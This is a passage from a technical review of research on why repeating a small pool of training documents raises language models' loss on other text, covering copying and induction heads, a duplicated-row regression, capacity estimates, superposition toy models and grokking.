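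Eight repeats raised the loss at every model size. On web text, the increase was 0.032 bits per byte for the smallest model and 0.022 for the largest. On code, it was 0.034 and 0.027. (Loss per byte doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.) At about four bytes per token, the largest model's increase on web text is roughly 0.06 nats per token. Two repeats raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte at any size.

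The increase in loss therefore shrank as the models grew, as it also did between the smallest and largest models that Chudnovsky and colleagues tested. The amount of wasted compute does not necessarily shrink, because a larger model needs more extra compute to undo the same increase in loss.

Chai and Xiong also varied the repeated fraction. In models with 45 million parameters, all nine combinations of repeated fraction and repeat count gave a higher loss than fresh data on web text, code and books. Their fitted formula implies that the damage at a given repeat count is roughly proportional to the repeated fraction. If so, repeating 1% of a corpus's tokens would do less than a tenth of the damage measured with 10%. However, the fit covers at most 32 repeats, and they didn't use weight decay, which can reduce the damage.

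Repeating data a few times can have a negligible effect on loss on unrelated text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, trained models on more than 100 tokens per parameter, a ratio closer to current practice than the Chinchilla rule. They kept the share of mathematical text fixed and compared training on each document once, twice and four times. Loss on scientific papers and news hardly changed and showed no consistent trend. Four repeats are far below the worst count for any model in the June study, so this result doesn't conflict with the peak.

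Li and colleagues also found that the best repeat count for a specialized subject rose slightly with model size, whereas the worst count in the June study fell. The best count gives the lowest loss on new text in the repeated subject, where extra passes teach the model something useful, while the worst count gives the highest loss on general text when the repeated pool is the same kind of text as the rest of the data.

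Neither follow-up repeated a small pool often enough to look for the peak. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the June formula predicts a peak at about 44 repeats, but Chai and Xiong stopped at eight. A sweep from 8 to several hundred repeats, with the same budget of 24 billion tokens, would test the formula on a model more than three times the size of the largest one used to fit it.

Counting exact copies may also understate repetition in larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), largely the same group as in the June study, argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A corpus with no exact copies could then still contain repetition for a large model.

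## Why does memorizing a small set of documents harm everything else?

Memorizing a small set of documents most likely interferes with predicting other text because the model uses the same parameters for both. The most damaging sets seem to fill only a small part of what a model can store, which is evidence against the explanation Hernandez and colleagues suspected, that memorization takes up capacity the model needs for language in general. The evidence for interference is indirect, because no experiment has traced how memorized documents raise test loss inside a language model.

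### A trade that lowers the training loss

Training lowers the average loss over all training tokens, repeated or not, so a model can improve its average by getting worse at most of them. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with rough numbers. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a model half its size has about 2.2, and fully memorized text has a loss of zero. Suppose a tenth of the tokens come from a repeated pool. If the larger model memorizes the pool, and its predictions of all other text become as poor as the smaller model's, its average training loss is

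0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats.

This is slightly below 2.0, so the training objective favors memorizing the small set of documents even though predictions on other text get worse. A developer who wants good predictions on new text gets the performance of a model half the size.

The same arithmetic works for any repeated fraction f. If memorizing the pool multiplies the loss on fresh text by 1 + δ, the exchange pays whenever

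δ < f ÷ (1 − f).

When 10% of the training tokens are repeated, memorizing them can lower the overall training loss as long as the loss on fresh text rises by no more than about 11%. The limit is about 3% when 3% of tokens are repeated, and at 50% the loss on fresh text could double. The measured damage stayed within these limits. Among runs with 10% repeated tokens, the worst had a test loss about 7% too high in 2022 and at most 4.2% too high in 2026. This is weak support for the explanation, because any model that lowers its training loss by memorizing must stay within the limit, whatever caused the damage.

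The calculation also doesn't show that the model has to do worse on everything else in order to memorize the pool. A model that memorized the pool and kept its loss of 2.0 on everything else would average 1.8 nats, which is lower still. Hernandez and colleagues recognized this gap and offered a conjecture about capacity to fill it. The conjecture also explains why the harm should peak at an intermediate number of repeats.

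If 5% of the data appears twice, the repeated data may be too large to store, and two presentations are too few to memorize it. The model learns from it much as it does from ordinary text, with little harm. If 0.01% of the data appears 1,000 times, the model memorizes it easily, but storing so little data takes up little capacity. The harm is greater between these extremes, where the model sees the repeated data often enough to memorize it and there is enough of it to take up significant capacity.

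An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li supports the claim that tiny pools are harmless. In one version of their biography dataset, seven eighths of the tokens described the same 1,000 people over and over. The models stored facts about the people in the remaining eighth just as well as models trained without the repetitive text. The experiment measured stored facts rather than loss on new text, so it covers only part of the question.

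### Damage to copying

Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether some of their models' abilities suffered more than others. They focused on copying because a model that can repeat a passage from earlier in its prompt is using a procedure that works for any content.

Transformers copy text partly using induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects earlier positions in a text and carries information from them to the current one. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes how an induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records the previous token at each position. The induction head finds positions where the recorded token matches the current token, then copies the token at those positions.

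Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "ley", where the model has stored the information that "urs" came before it, and raises the probability of "ley". Finding the right position is called prefix matching. Researchers measure it on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing the language doesn't help. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) credits a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues with linking these heads to in-context learning, the ability to improve at a task from text in the prompt.

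Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring each model's loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated 11 times. They then estimated the size of a model trained without repeats that would have the same loss. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the worst repeat count, several models copied only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary test text, the repeated data reduced effective model size by at most a factor of 1.15.

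The failure was more obvious in two-layer models trained with 50% repeated data. Normally, a model predicts each further copy of the paragraph better than the last, but at the worst repeat count the loss did not fall at all from one copy to the next. Shortening the passage from 1,463 characters to 125 made no difference, so prompt length alone did not cause the failure.

The results for prefix matching are less uniform, and the paper gives different figures for the same 3% runs. Its summary reports an average loss of 32% of effective size, which matches the 1.47-fold average in a figure caption (1 ÷ 1.47 is 0.68). The main text gives a twofold loss without calling it an average, so it may describe a worse case. All of these exceed the 1.15-fold loss on test text. At higher repeated fractions, prefix matching did not always suffer more than general performance, but it suffered far more in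 one model with 1.5 million parameters and 50% repeated data. That model's test loss matched that of a model with 30,000 parameters, while its prefix matching was only as good as that of a model with 2,000.

A small decline can look large when expressed in terms of effective size, for copying as well as for test loss, so the threefold figure doesn't mean that copying accounts for most of the rise in test loss.

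The damage is easier to see in individual words. Hernandez and colleagues compared a one-layer model trained with 10% repeated data to a control model on the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph. After "Pot", the control model gave "ters" a probability above 97%, a loss of about 0.03 nats. The model trained on repeats gave it less than 4%, a loss of more than 3.2 nats.

The model in this example has only one layer, so it cannot form induction heads, which need two. It copies with a cruder rule called a skip-trigram, which predicts "ters" after "Pot" if "Pot" was followed by "ters" earlier in the text. Repetition therefore damaged copying even in a model without induction heads.

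The two-layer model trained on repeated data sometimes did slightly better than the control on repeated names, but it failed badly at looser copying. It assigned the "ley" in "unDursleyish" a probability of 0.4%, compared with 68% for the control.

### What the copying results leave open

Hernandez and colleagues used logit attribution to find out how the induction head had failed in a two-layer model. This method measures how much each head directly adds to the score of each possible next token. They saw faint signs that the induction head had become weaker and that other heads had outweighed it, but no clear evidence of either. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that a skip-trigram head seems to have replaced the induction head entirely in one two-layer model, but the attribution results are too weak to establish that.

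The experimenters controlled the amount of repetition, so they can fairly conclude that it damaged copying. However, damaged copying is only correlated with higher test loss. Memorization may have harmed many abilities at once, with copying among the most sensitive. Researchers could test whether damaged copying causes the higher loss by restoring the induction heads in a damaged model and measuring how much of the lost performance returns.

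Experiments on undamaged models suggest that such a repair might not be enough. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) switched off the strongest induction head in each of several small open models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. Performance dropped significantly in three models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer did as much harm or more. In the smallest model tested, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward block and by 1.41 without the head.

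Repetition does not always harm these circuits either. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work that links repetition in training data to the emergence of induction heads, and its experiments repeat sentences within a single training passage to improve recall. The effect probably depends on where the earlier copy is. A model can predict a second copy in the same passage by looking back, but if the earlier copy appeared thousands of training steps ago, the model can predict the text only from its weights. Once a model has memorized a document, it can also predict the repeated names in it without looking back, so that document no longer rewards copying much. This is a plausible cause of the damage, but nine tenths of the tokens in the 10% runs still rewarded copying.

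### A regression with duplicated rows

Repetition can do harm without attention heads, or even a neural network. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression, where they could derive the test loss exactly.

Each example in their regression consists of p numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label is a weighted sum of all of them, with no added noise, but the learner has access only to the first m. With x_in for the observed coordinates, x_out for the hidden ones, and β_in and β_out for their true weights,

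y = x_in · β_in + x_out · β_out.

The second term is unrelated to anything the learner observes, so it acts as random error with variance s² = ‖β_out‖². When the learner fits weights to the observed coordinates by least squares, it fits some of this error as if it were real structure.

The training set contains n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each. All r copies of an example have the same hidden coordinates and therefore the same hidden error, z, which has variance s². Together they shift the fit by r × z, which has variance r²s². The errors of r different examples would partly cancel, so their sum would have a variance of only rs², r times smaller than for the copies.

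To write the test loss, let C_u be the sum of x_in x_inᵀ over the unique examples, a matrix that records how much data there is in each direction. Let C_d be the same sum over the repeated examples, counting each once. With A = C_u + rC_d,

test loss = s² × [1 + tr(A⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) A⁻¹)],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The 1 stands for the hidden signal, which no choice of weights can recover. The trace is the extra loss from badly fitted weights. Copies count r times in A, the apparent amount of data, but r² times in the error.

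A simplified case shows how this produces a peak. Take 100 observed coordinates, 900 unique examples and 100 rows for the pool, so that a tenth of all rows are repeats. Assume that the unique examples cover every direction evenly, which makes C_u equal to 900 times the identity matrix. Assume also that each pool example lies along a coordinate of its own, with squared length 100, the average for a random example with 100 coordinates. A direction without a pool example then adds 1/900, or 0.0011, to the trace. A direction with one adds

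(900 + 100r²) ÷ (900 + 100r)².

At 10 repeats, the pool has 10 examples, and each adds 10,900 ÷ 1,900², or 0.0030. The other 90 directions add 0.1000 between them, for a total of 0.130.

| Repeats of each example | Examples in the pool | Extra loss per affected direction | Total extra loss, in units of s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0017 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0030 | 0.130 |
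| 20 | 5 | 0.0049 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0084 | 0.118 |

More repeats distort each affected direction more but affect fewer directions. The distortion per direction cannot exceed 0.01. It reaches that limit when the fit passes exactly through the pool example, after which further copies change nothing. Deleting the pool would give an extra loss of 0.111, so even 100 copies of a single example are worse than no pool. If the error term grew with r instead of r², each affected direction would add only 1 ÷ (900 + 100r), and repeated rows would always be better than none.

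Chudnovsky and colleagues' full formula matched direct simulations to numerical precision. When repeats made up a tenth of the training budget, the simulated learners' data efficiency was lowest at intermediate repeat counts and partly recovered at extreme ones.

The regression is less successful at predicting where the peak falls. In the simplified case, the worst repeat count works out at

r = n ÷ m + 4n ÷ (n − m),

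or 13.5 with the numbers above. If the model and the dataset grow in proportion, as in compute-optimal training, this value stays the same. In the language models of the 2026 study, the worst repeat count instead fell almost in inverse proportion to size. Doubling the data alone would raise the regression's value to about 22, although the language models' worst repeat count hardly depended on the token budget.

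Chudnovsky and colleagues offer the regression only as a statistical analogue, but it shows that duplication alone can produce a peak. It also shows that the peak need not occur at the largest pool the learner can fit exactly. With 100 coordinates, the learner could fit up to 100 pool examples exactly, yet the most harmful pool has about seven.

### Does the pool fill the model?

By the earlier storage estimates, the most harmful pool fills about 10% of the capacity of the 2022 model with 800 million parameters and about 1% of the capacity of the largest 2026 model. Neither study published this calculation. Using each model's loss to estimate the information it must store per token changes the results little. At 2.0 nats per token, the 2022 pool contains about 290 million bits, still 10% of capacity. At 3.0 nats, the 2026 pool contains about 19 million bits, or 1.6% of capacity, and excluding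 that model's vocabulary tables from its capacity raises the share to 3.2%.

The 2022 model did worst when the pool was repeated about 100 times. If the harm came from filling the model's capacity, it should have done worst at 10 repeats, which at that budget means a pool of about a billion tokens. But these shares of capacity assume 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure that Morris and colleagues measured after training on each random string hundreds or thousands of times. Even that much repetition did not always fill a model. When they looked more closely at one model, it had filled only about 82% and 55% of its capacity on the two largest datasets, where each string appeared roughly 500 and 250 times, going by the published settings. They expected both percentages to rise with more training.

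A fairer comparison would use how much a model can store from text repeated about 100 times amid other text. Allen-Zhu and Li came close to measuring this. Their models stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 repetitions, but this fell to as little as about 0.05 bits when seven eighths of the training tokens described people who each appeared less than once on average. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed storage rate.

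| Assumed storage per parameter | Share filled in the 2022 model | Share filled in the 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits (Morris and colleagues, random strings) | 10% | 1.6% |
| 1 bit (Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations) | 36% | 6% |
| 0.785 bits (Song and Ye, random labels) | 46% | 7% |
| 0.05 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations amid other facts) | 720% | 113% |

The lowest rate cannot be right for the 2022 model. Its training loss on the pool approached zero, so it must have stored nearly all of the 290 million bits, or about 0.36 bits per parameter. The rate is harder to rule out for the 2026 model, because the published curves plot loss on held-out text and don't show how much of the pool the model had stored. The pool that did the most harm may have been close to the most that model could memorize in the time available. The arithmetic is therefore evidence against the idea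 that the pool uses up a model's total capacity, but not against a lower limit set by short training.

Another result from Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that even the tighter limit was not caused by a lack of capacity. When they added one special token to the start of every useful biography and changed nothing else in training, the 20-fold loss of storage shrank to twofold. The token gave the models no extra parameters, so they must already have had the capacity to store the facts. It probably helped them distinguish the useful biographies from the rest.

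Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, reached a similar conclusion by trying to remove memorized text from trained models. When the memorized sequences resembled natural language, they became entangled with the model's general language ability, so removing them damaged that ability. The researchers then designed a network in which each repeated sequence activates its own set of neurons. They reported that, with a billion parameters and a billion tokens, this isolated the memorized text while the model still generalized well.

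If interference causes the harm, setting neurons aside for memorization should make the peak much smaller when a network trains on a repeated pool at the worst repeat count. It should not help if the network lacks capacity. Hernandez and colleagues proposed another approach, identifying the parameters that store memorized data and tracking how they compete with induction heads during training. This is hard in a language model but easier in very small networks, where memorized examples can appear as data-point features, directions that each represent a single training example.

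## What does a toy model show about superposition and memorization?

A toy model published in 2023 shows that a network can store whole training examples the same way it stores general features of its input, as directions in a small space. As the number of training examples grows, the network switches from storing the examples to storing general features, and its test loss peaks in between. An example that repeats often enough can also displace a general feature, and this kind of interference could explain the damage from repeated text. No one has yet demonstrated the same switch inside a language model.

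### Five features in two dimensions

The activations of a network layer are a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in that space. If the direction for each feature had to be at right angles to all the others, a layer could represent no more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks that represent more. Each network compresses an input x into a shorter list h, then tries to rebuild the input:

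h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the matrix W gives one feature's direction. The biases b are adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′.

Suppose there are five features and h has two dimensions. If the features are usually active, the network represents the two most important and drops the others. If the features are sparse, meaning usually zero, it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

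Neighboring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then Wᵀh is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false signals from the neighbors. Feature 1 is then 0.69, and slightly longer vectors would bring it back to 1.

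The scheme fails when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the same calculation gives zero for both and 0.31 for feature 2, which was inactive. This error is called interference, and superposition is worthwhile only if interference is rare. In one of Elhage and colleagues' pentagons, each feature was active 5% of the time, so only about a tenth of the inputs with any active feature had more than one.

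They also defined a feature's dimensionality, the share of a dimension it has to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² ÷ Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features overlap with its direction. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension.

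### Storing examples instead of features

The 2022 networks trained on unlimited fresh data, so they had nothing to memorize. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples because they were interested in how a language model memorizes text word for word. Using a separate neuron for each memorized passage would be very wasteful. Since only one passage applies at a time, a model could store passages in superposition with little interference between them.

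Their inputs had 10,000 features. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten were active in a typical example. They then rescaled every input to length 1 to make memorization easier. In the main experiments, h had two dimensions. Training ran for 50,000 steps, each on the full dataset, so every step was an epoch.

When T was small, the feature directions in W were scattered messily, but the compressed training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network represented each example as if it were a feature, and Henighan and colleagues call the resulting directions data-point features.

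Sparse inputs make memorization possible because they rarely overlap. Any two examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, so in a small dataset most features are active in at most one example. The network can map an example's roughly ten active features to a single direction and reconstruct the whole example from it.

The dimensionality of a training example uses the earlier formula with the compressed example h_i = WX_i in place of the feature direction:

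D_i = ‖h_i‖² ÷ Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)².

In a regular polygon, all the vectors have the same length L. The squared cosines of the angles from one corner to all T corners, including itself, add up to T ÷ 2, so

D_i = L² ÷ (L² × T ÷ 2) = 2 ÷ T.

With m hidden dimensions shared equally, the general result is m ÷ T.

Larger polygons require longer vectors. As the corners get closer together, the bias has to cancel a stronger false signal from each neighbor, which leaves less of the correct one. For examples that share no features, exact recall requires

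L² × (1 − cos(360° ÷ T)) = 1.

| Training examples | Angle between neighbors | Dimensionality of each example | Vector length for exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 12° | 0.07 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.02 | 22.5 |

With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of such examples. In practice, the vectors in Henighan and colleagues' networks were longest with about 30 examples and much shorter with larger datasets.

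### A peak without label noise

With about 5,000 or more examples, the networks learned general features, arranging five of them as a pentagon and largely ignoring the other 9,995. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and test loss rose to a peak. Henighan and colleagues averaged the loss over four random training sets at each size, so the peak does not come from one unusual training set.

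The test loss peaked at only about 1.01. Every input has length 1, so a network that always output zeros would have a loss of 1, slightly better than the networks at the peak. Learning five of the 10,000 features perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.0005. The switch from examples to features therefore greatly changes the network's internals but barely changes its test loss. The loss also has almost no room for a first descent, so in two dimensions the curve mostly rises and then falls.

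Henighan and colleagues attribute this peak to compression. Wrong labels can't cause it, because the correct output is the input itself. The network can't record 10,000 features in two numbers, so some error is unavoidable. It can fit that error on its training examples without improving on new ones. The hidden coordinates in Chudnovsky and colleagues' regression had a similar effect.

The peak also appeared in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. When Henighan and colleagues varied the hidden dimension and the dataset size together, they found regions where a larger network or more data raised test loss. In networks with four hidden dimensions, training for longer or reducing weight decay made the peak higher. Raising weight decay to 1.0, a hundred times the usual setting, removed the peak. This fits the polygon calculation, because weight decay penalizes the long vectors that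 exact memorization requires.

### How well the result replicates

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment and published his results alongside the paper. He found the same three regimes, but his networks stopped memorizing cleanly at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and began to learn general features at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. The largest discrepancy was in test loss, which reached 5,000 in the middle regime.

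He ran the networks several times and could not find the cause. His biases were up to three times larger than the original ones, but that alone would raise a squared error only about ninefold. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in some training setting and were not very concerned, because they cared whether the transition exists rather than where it falls. That is reasonable for a toy problem, but it means the height of the peak and the exact dataset sizes are of little use for predicting how other networks behave.

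Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, tested whether the effect depended on the setup. He used 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, and found very similar shapes and a similar peak. The peak also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers. In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, he reports that the peak in his smaller setup occurred at a dataset size ten times smaller than in the original.

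### When do features replace examples?

Jermyn then tested two explanations for the dataset size at which networks begin to learn features. The first was that memorization fails because weight decay keeps the vectors too short. If so, stronger weight decay should make networks begin to learn features at smaller dataset sizes. The second was that a network can recognize a feature only after it has appeared several times in different combinations.

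Changing how often features were active moved the transition, but changing weight decay did not. The networks learned features once each one had appeared about ten times in the training set. At the original activity rate of 0.1%, that is about 10,000 examples, between the 5,000 in the original paper and the 20,000 in Jermyn's replication. Hobbhahn's result also fits, since his features were active ten times as often, though he also changed the number of features.

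Weight decay therefore affects the height of the peak but not the point where the model switches from memorizing examples to representing features. This differs from the web-text experiments of Morris and colleagues, in which the peak came where the data filled the model's capacity. Jermyn considered his explanation incomplete because it matched the results less closely in networks with more hidden dimensions.

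In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a collection of informal notes, Jermyn and two of the paper's original authors reported training the toy networks with a range of learning rates. They found that memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. The confusing middle regime was an artifact, because training had not reached the best solution in the earlier networks. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that networks with two hidden dimensions are much harder to train than those with three.

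Better-trained networks also changed how they memorized as the dataset grew. Up to about 1,000 examples, they stored individual examples. Beyond that, too many examples shared features for exact memorization, and the networks gradually shifted to storing clusters of related examples. At about 500,000 examples, they switched abruptly to storing features, because this now gave a lower training loss than memorizing. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a similar comparison of training losses to predict when image generators memorize.

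At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. So ten appearances is probably where ordinary training starts to find the features, well before they give the lowest training loss. The update is about training loss, so it doesn't show where the peak in test loss would fall in better-trained networks. I expect some peak would remain, because the original experiments also found one in networks with more than three hidden dimensions, which trained much more consistently. Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

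### One example repeated five times

The extension closest to repeated training text uses a large dataset in which only a few examples repeat. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn five general features, but showed it one example five times. The network stored that example as one corner of its pentagon and kept only four of the general features. When Jermyn repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and lost all its general features.

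Counting feature appearances gives a rough estimate of when memorizing a repeated example lowers the training loss more than learning one feature does. With 30,000 examples, each feature appears about 30 times. An example with ten active features that appears five times accounts for 50 feature appearances, so memorizing it lowers the loss more. Two copies account for only 20 and three for 30, which fits Jermyn's finding that two or three copies made no visible difference.

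In general, if N is the number of possible features and R is the number of copies, memorizing pays when

R > T ÷ N,

up to a constant factor. How sparse the features are does not matter, because sparsity reduces the benefits of both options equally. For large datasets, Jermyn's experiments roughly followed the line R = 0.4 × T ÷ N. Small datasets required more copies than T ÷ N. The results were noisy, and he used a rough test of memorization, which was whether the repeated example ranked in the top 0.1% by dimensionality.

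The experiment suggests how memorization could harm a model without filling its storage. The toy network has 20,000 weights and 10,000 biases, so it could store about 108,000 bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers. Recording which ten features are active in an example takes about 110 bits, and their values take perhaps another 80. The repeated example would therefore use about 0.2% of the network's storage, yet it displaces a fifth of the features. This is because room is scarce in the two-dimensional layer, where every direction interferes with the others.

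This resembles the puzzle in the transformer experiments, where the most harmful pools seemed to fill only a small part of the model. But a language model's layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for far more directions, and a transformer could store a document without giving it its own direction. The toy calculation also doesn't explain why repetition harms larger transformers at lower repeat counts, because it doesn't include the hidden dimension.

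### Looking for memorized examples in real networks

Henighan and colleagues call it the most obvious open question whether their theory applies to real models at all. Chris Olah, one of the authors, made a first attempt with a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and has 512 hidden units. Memorized examples in such a network probably activate some general features too, so he looked for the direction v that best separates an example from the rest:

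D*_i = the largest value, over all v, of (v · h_i)² ÷ Σ_j (v · h_j)².

Most digits had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones and tended to look strange. Olah thought the network might have memorized them, but stressed that the evidence was far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, gives good reason to doubt that the score measures memorization. In the toy model, the score tracked the change from memorizing to generalizing. On MNIST, however, the curve of scores looked almost the same before and after training, and an untrained network, which has not memorized anything, ranked the digits in nearly the same order as a trained one.

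This may be because the formula for the score is equivalent to what statisticians call leverage, a measure of how unusual a data point is compared with the others. A strangely drawn digit will have high leverage in almost any network, whether or not the network has memorized it. A useful measure of memorization would have to compare an example's score with its score in a network trained without it.

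The clearest evidence from larger networks comes from image generators. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a small two-layer network that removes noise from images. The paper proves that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are different enough from each other, storing one image per unit is a stable solution. When such a network was trained on five photographs of faces, its weights looked like the photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the weights captured general statistics of faces.

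They also found related patterns in full-sized image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Memorized images strongly activated a few neurons, while new images produced more even activity. When the training data were unbalanced, a model could memorize the rare kinds of image and generalize on the common ones, much as the toy network mixed examples with features. However, the memorizing solution in the proof gives every image its own unit, so it supports the idea that networks store individual examples but doesn't show that they store them in superposition.

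### Evidence from language models

Superposition seems to be common in language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they represent many features in overlapping directions, and that their losses agree with a toy model in which loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. If this overlap already limits how well language models predict text, adding directions for memorized documents could plausibly make their predictions worse. But the study covered features in general, without checking for memorized examples.

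In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured curvature in the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Curvature is how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to changes in some directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many passages. Directions that the model uses for text in general have moderate curvature for nearly every passage, so their average is higher.

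The researchers sorted the directions by average curvature and compared how strongly each group responded to memorized text and to other text. At the input to one layer, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature responded about 23% more strongly to memorized text, while the 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Removing low-curvature components from the weights greatly reduced the model's ability to recite memorized passages, including ones the researchers had not targeted. The model could still reason logically, but it got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts.

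This fits the prediction that memorized examples use their own directions. But the separation is only partial, and it applies to groups of weight directions rather than to a single activation direction for each passage. Merullo and colleagues think memorization is probably spread widely through the network. The damage to arithmetic suggests that the low-curvature directions include narrow skills as well as memorized text.

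Other work points to more specific locations for memorization. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorized sequences through the training of the Pythia models, another open family. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorizing and forgetting, and changing a small set of influential parameters could remove memorization from the finished models. This shows that recall depends on those parameters, though they probably hold other information too, given the entanglement that Ghosal and colleagues found.

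A network may also memorize efficiently without giving each item a direction that researchers can recognize. Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, an informal blog post, describes a small network that learned a table of random bits. The network stored about 2 bits per parameter and spread the solution across nearly all its neurons. The best scheme he could construct by hand stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, so he could not fully explain how the network did it.

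The switch from many stored items to a few general features has some support outside the 2023 toy model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features in a small network as it learned addition modulo 53. The network used many overlapping features while it was memorizing, and the number fell sharply when it began to generalize. However, the drop came with more training rather than more data, and the task was arithmetic rather than text.

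Real text also breaks the toy model's assumptions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most research on superposition uses sparse, uncorrelated features, while words and topics tend to occur together. The distinction between an example and a feature is also less clear in text. A standard software license is a single document, but it appears on so many web pages that memorizing it helps a model predict the text of new pages.

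A direct test would train small transformers on data that includes a pool of repeated documents, varying the number of repeats, and train a control model only on fresh text. Researchers would look for directions that respond to just one document in the pool, and for features that the control model has but the others lack. Deleting the single-document directions should stop a model from reproducing those documents. If those directions had displaced general features, further training on fresh text should then restore the missing features, and do so faster than in a model that kept the memorized documents.

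## What else could explain the change from memorizing to generalizing?

A model may change from memorizing to generalizing because it learns the general solution more slowly than it memorizes, or because the general solution works with smaller weights. Researchers have used both ideas to explain double descent together with grokking, in which test performance improves long after a model has fitted its training data. Neither idea depends on superposition. But most of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, and no experiment has compared the explanations in models trained on a repeated pool of text.

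### How grokking resembles double descent

In a typical case of grokking, a network's test accuracy stays near chance long after it has learned its training questions, then climbs to nearly 100%. The 2022 paper that named grokking treats it as distinct from double descent because grokking happens far past the interpolation threshold.

The contrast depends partly on the measure. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, replicated one of the original modular division runs. Test accuracy showed ordinary grokking, but test loss in the same run fell, rose and fell again. They traced the early improvement to a simple rule, that zero divided by anything is zero. The network learned this rule quickly, and it also held for new questions.

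Accuracy on the other questions then dropped below chance. In modular division, dividing the same nonzero number by different divisors always gives different answers, so an answer the network has memorized for one question is wrong for every other question with the same dividend.

### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies and colleagues explain both curves with three kinds of pattern. Heuristics are quick to learn and work on new examples. Overfitting patterns take a little longer and work only on the training set. The third kind is slow to learn but generalizes well. At time t, the probability that a pattern classifies a training example correctly is

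p(t) = γ ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − b))),

where γ is the highest value it reaches, α is how fast it develops and b is when it develops. Strong heuristics and a moderately useful slow pattern produce double descent. Weak heuristics and a perfect slow pattern produce grokking.

The model needs another assumption to reach perfect test accuracy. Suppose an overfitting pattern and a slow pattern both classify every training example correctly, but only the slow one works on new examples. The model averages the two, which gives a test accuracy of 50%. Davies and colleagues raise this to 100% by assuming that the slow pattern is "preferred" and overrides the other. This assumption represents training's tendency to favor some solutions, but the model does not explain where that tendency comes from.

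They also proposed that making a network bigger has much the same effect as training it for longer. To test this, they trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply near the width at which the networks fitted the training set, and fell again. Networks had to be larger to reach high test accuracy than to fit the training set. This was the first demonstration of grokking across model sizes.

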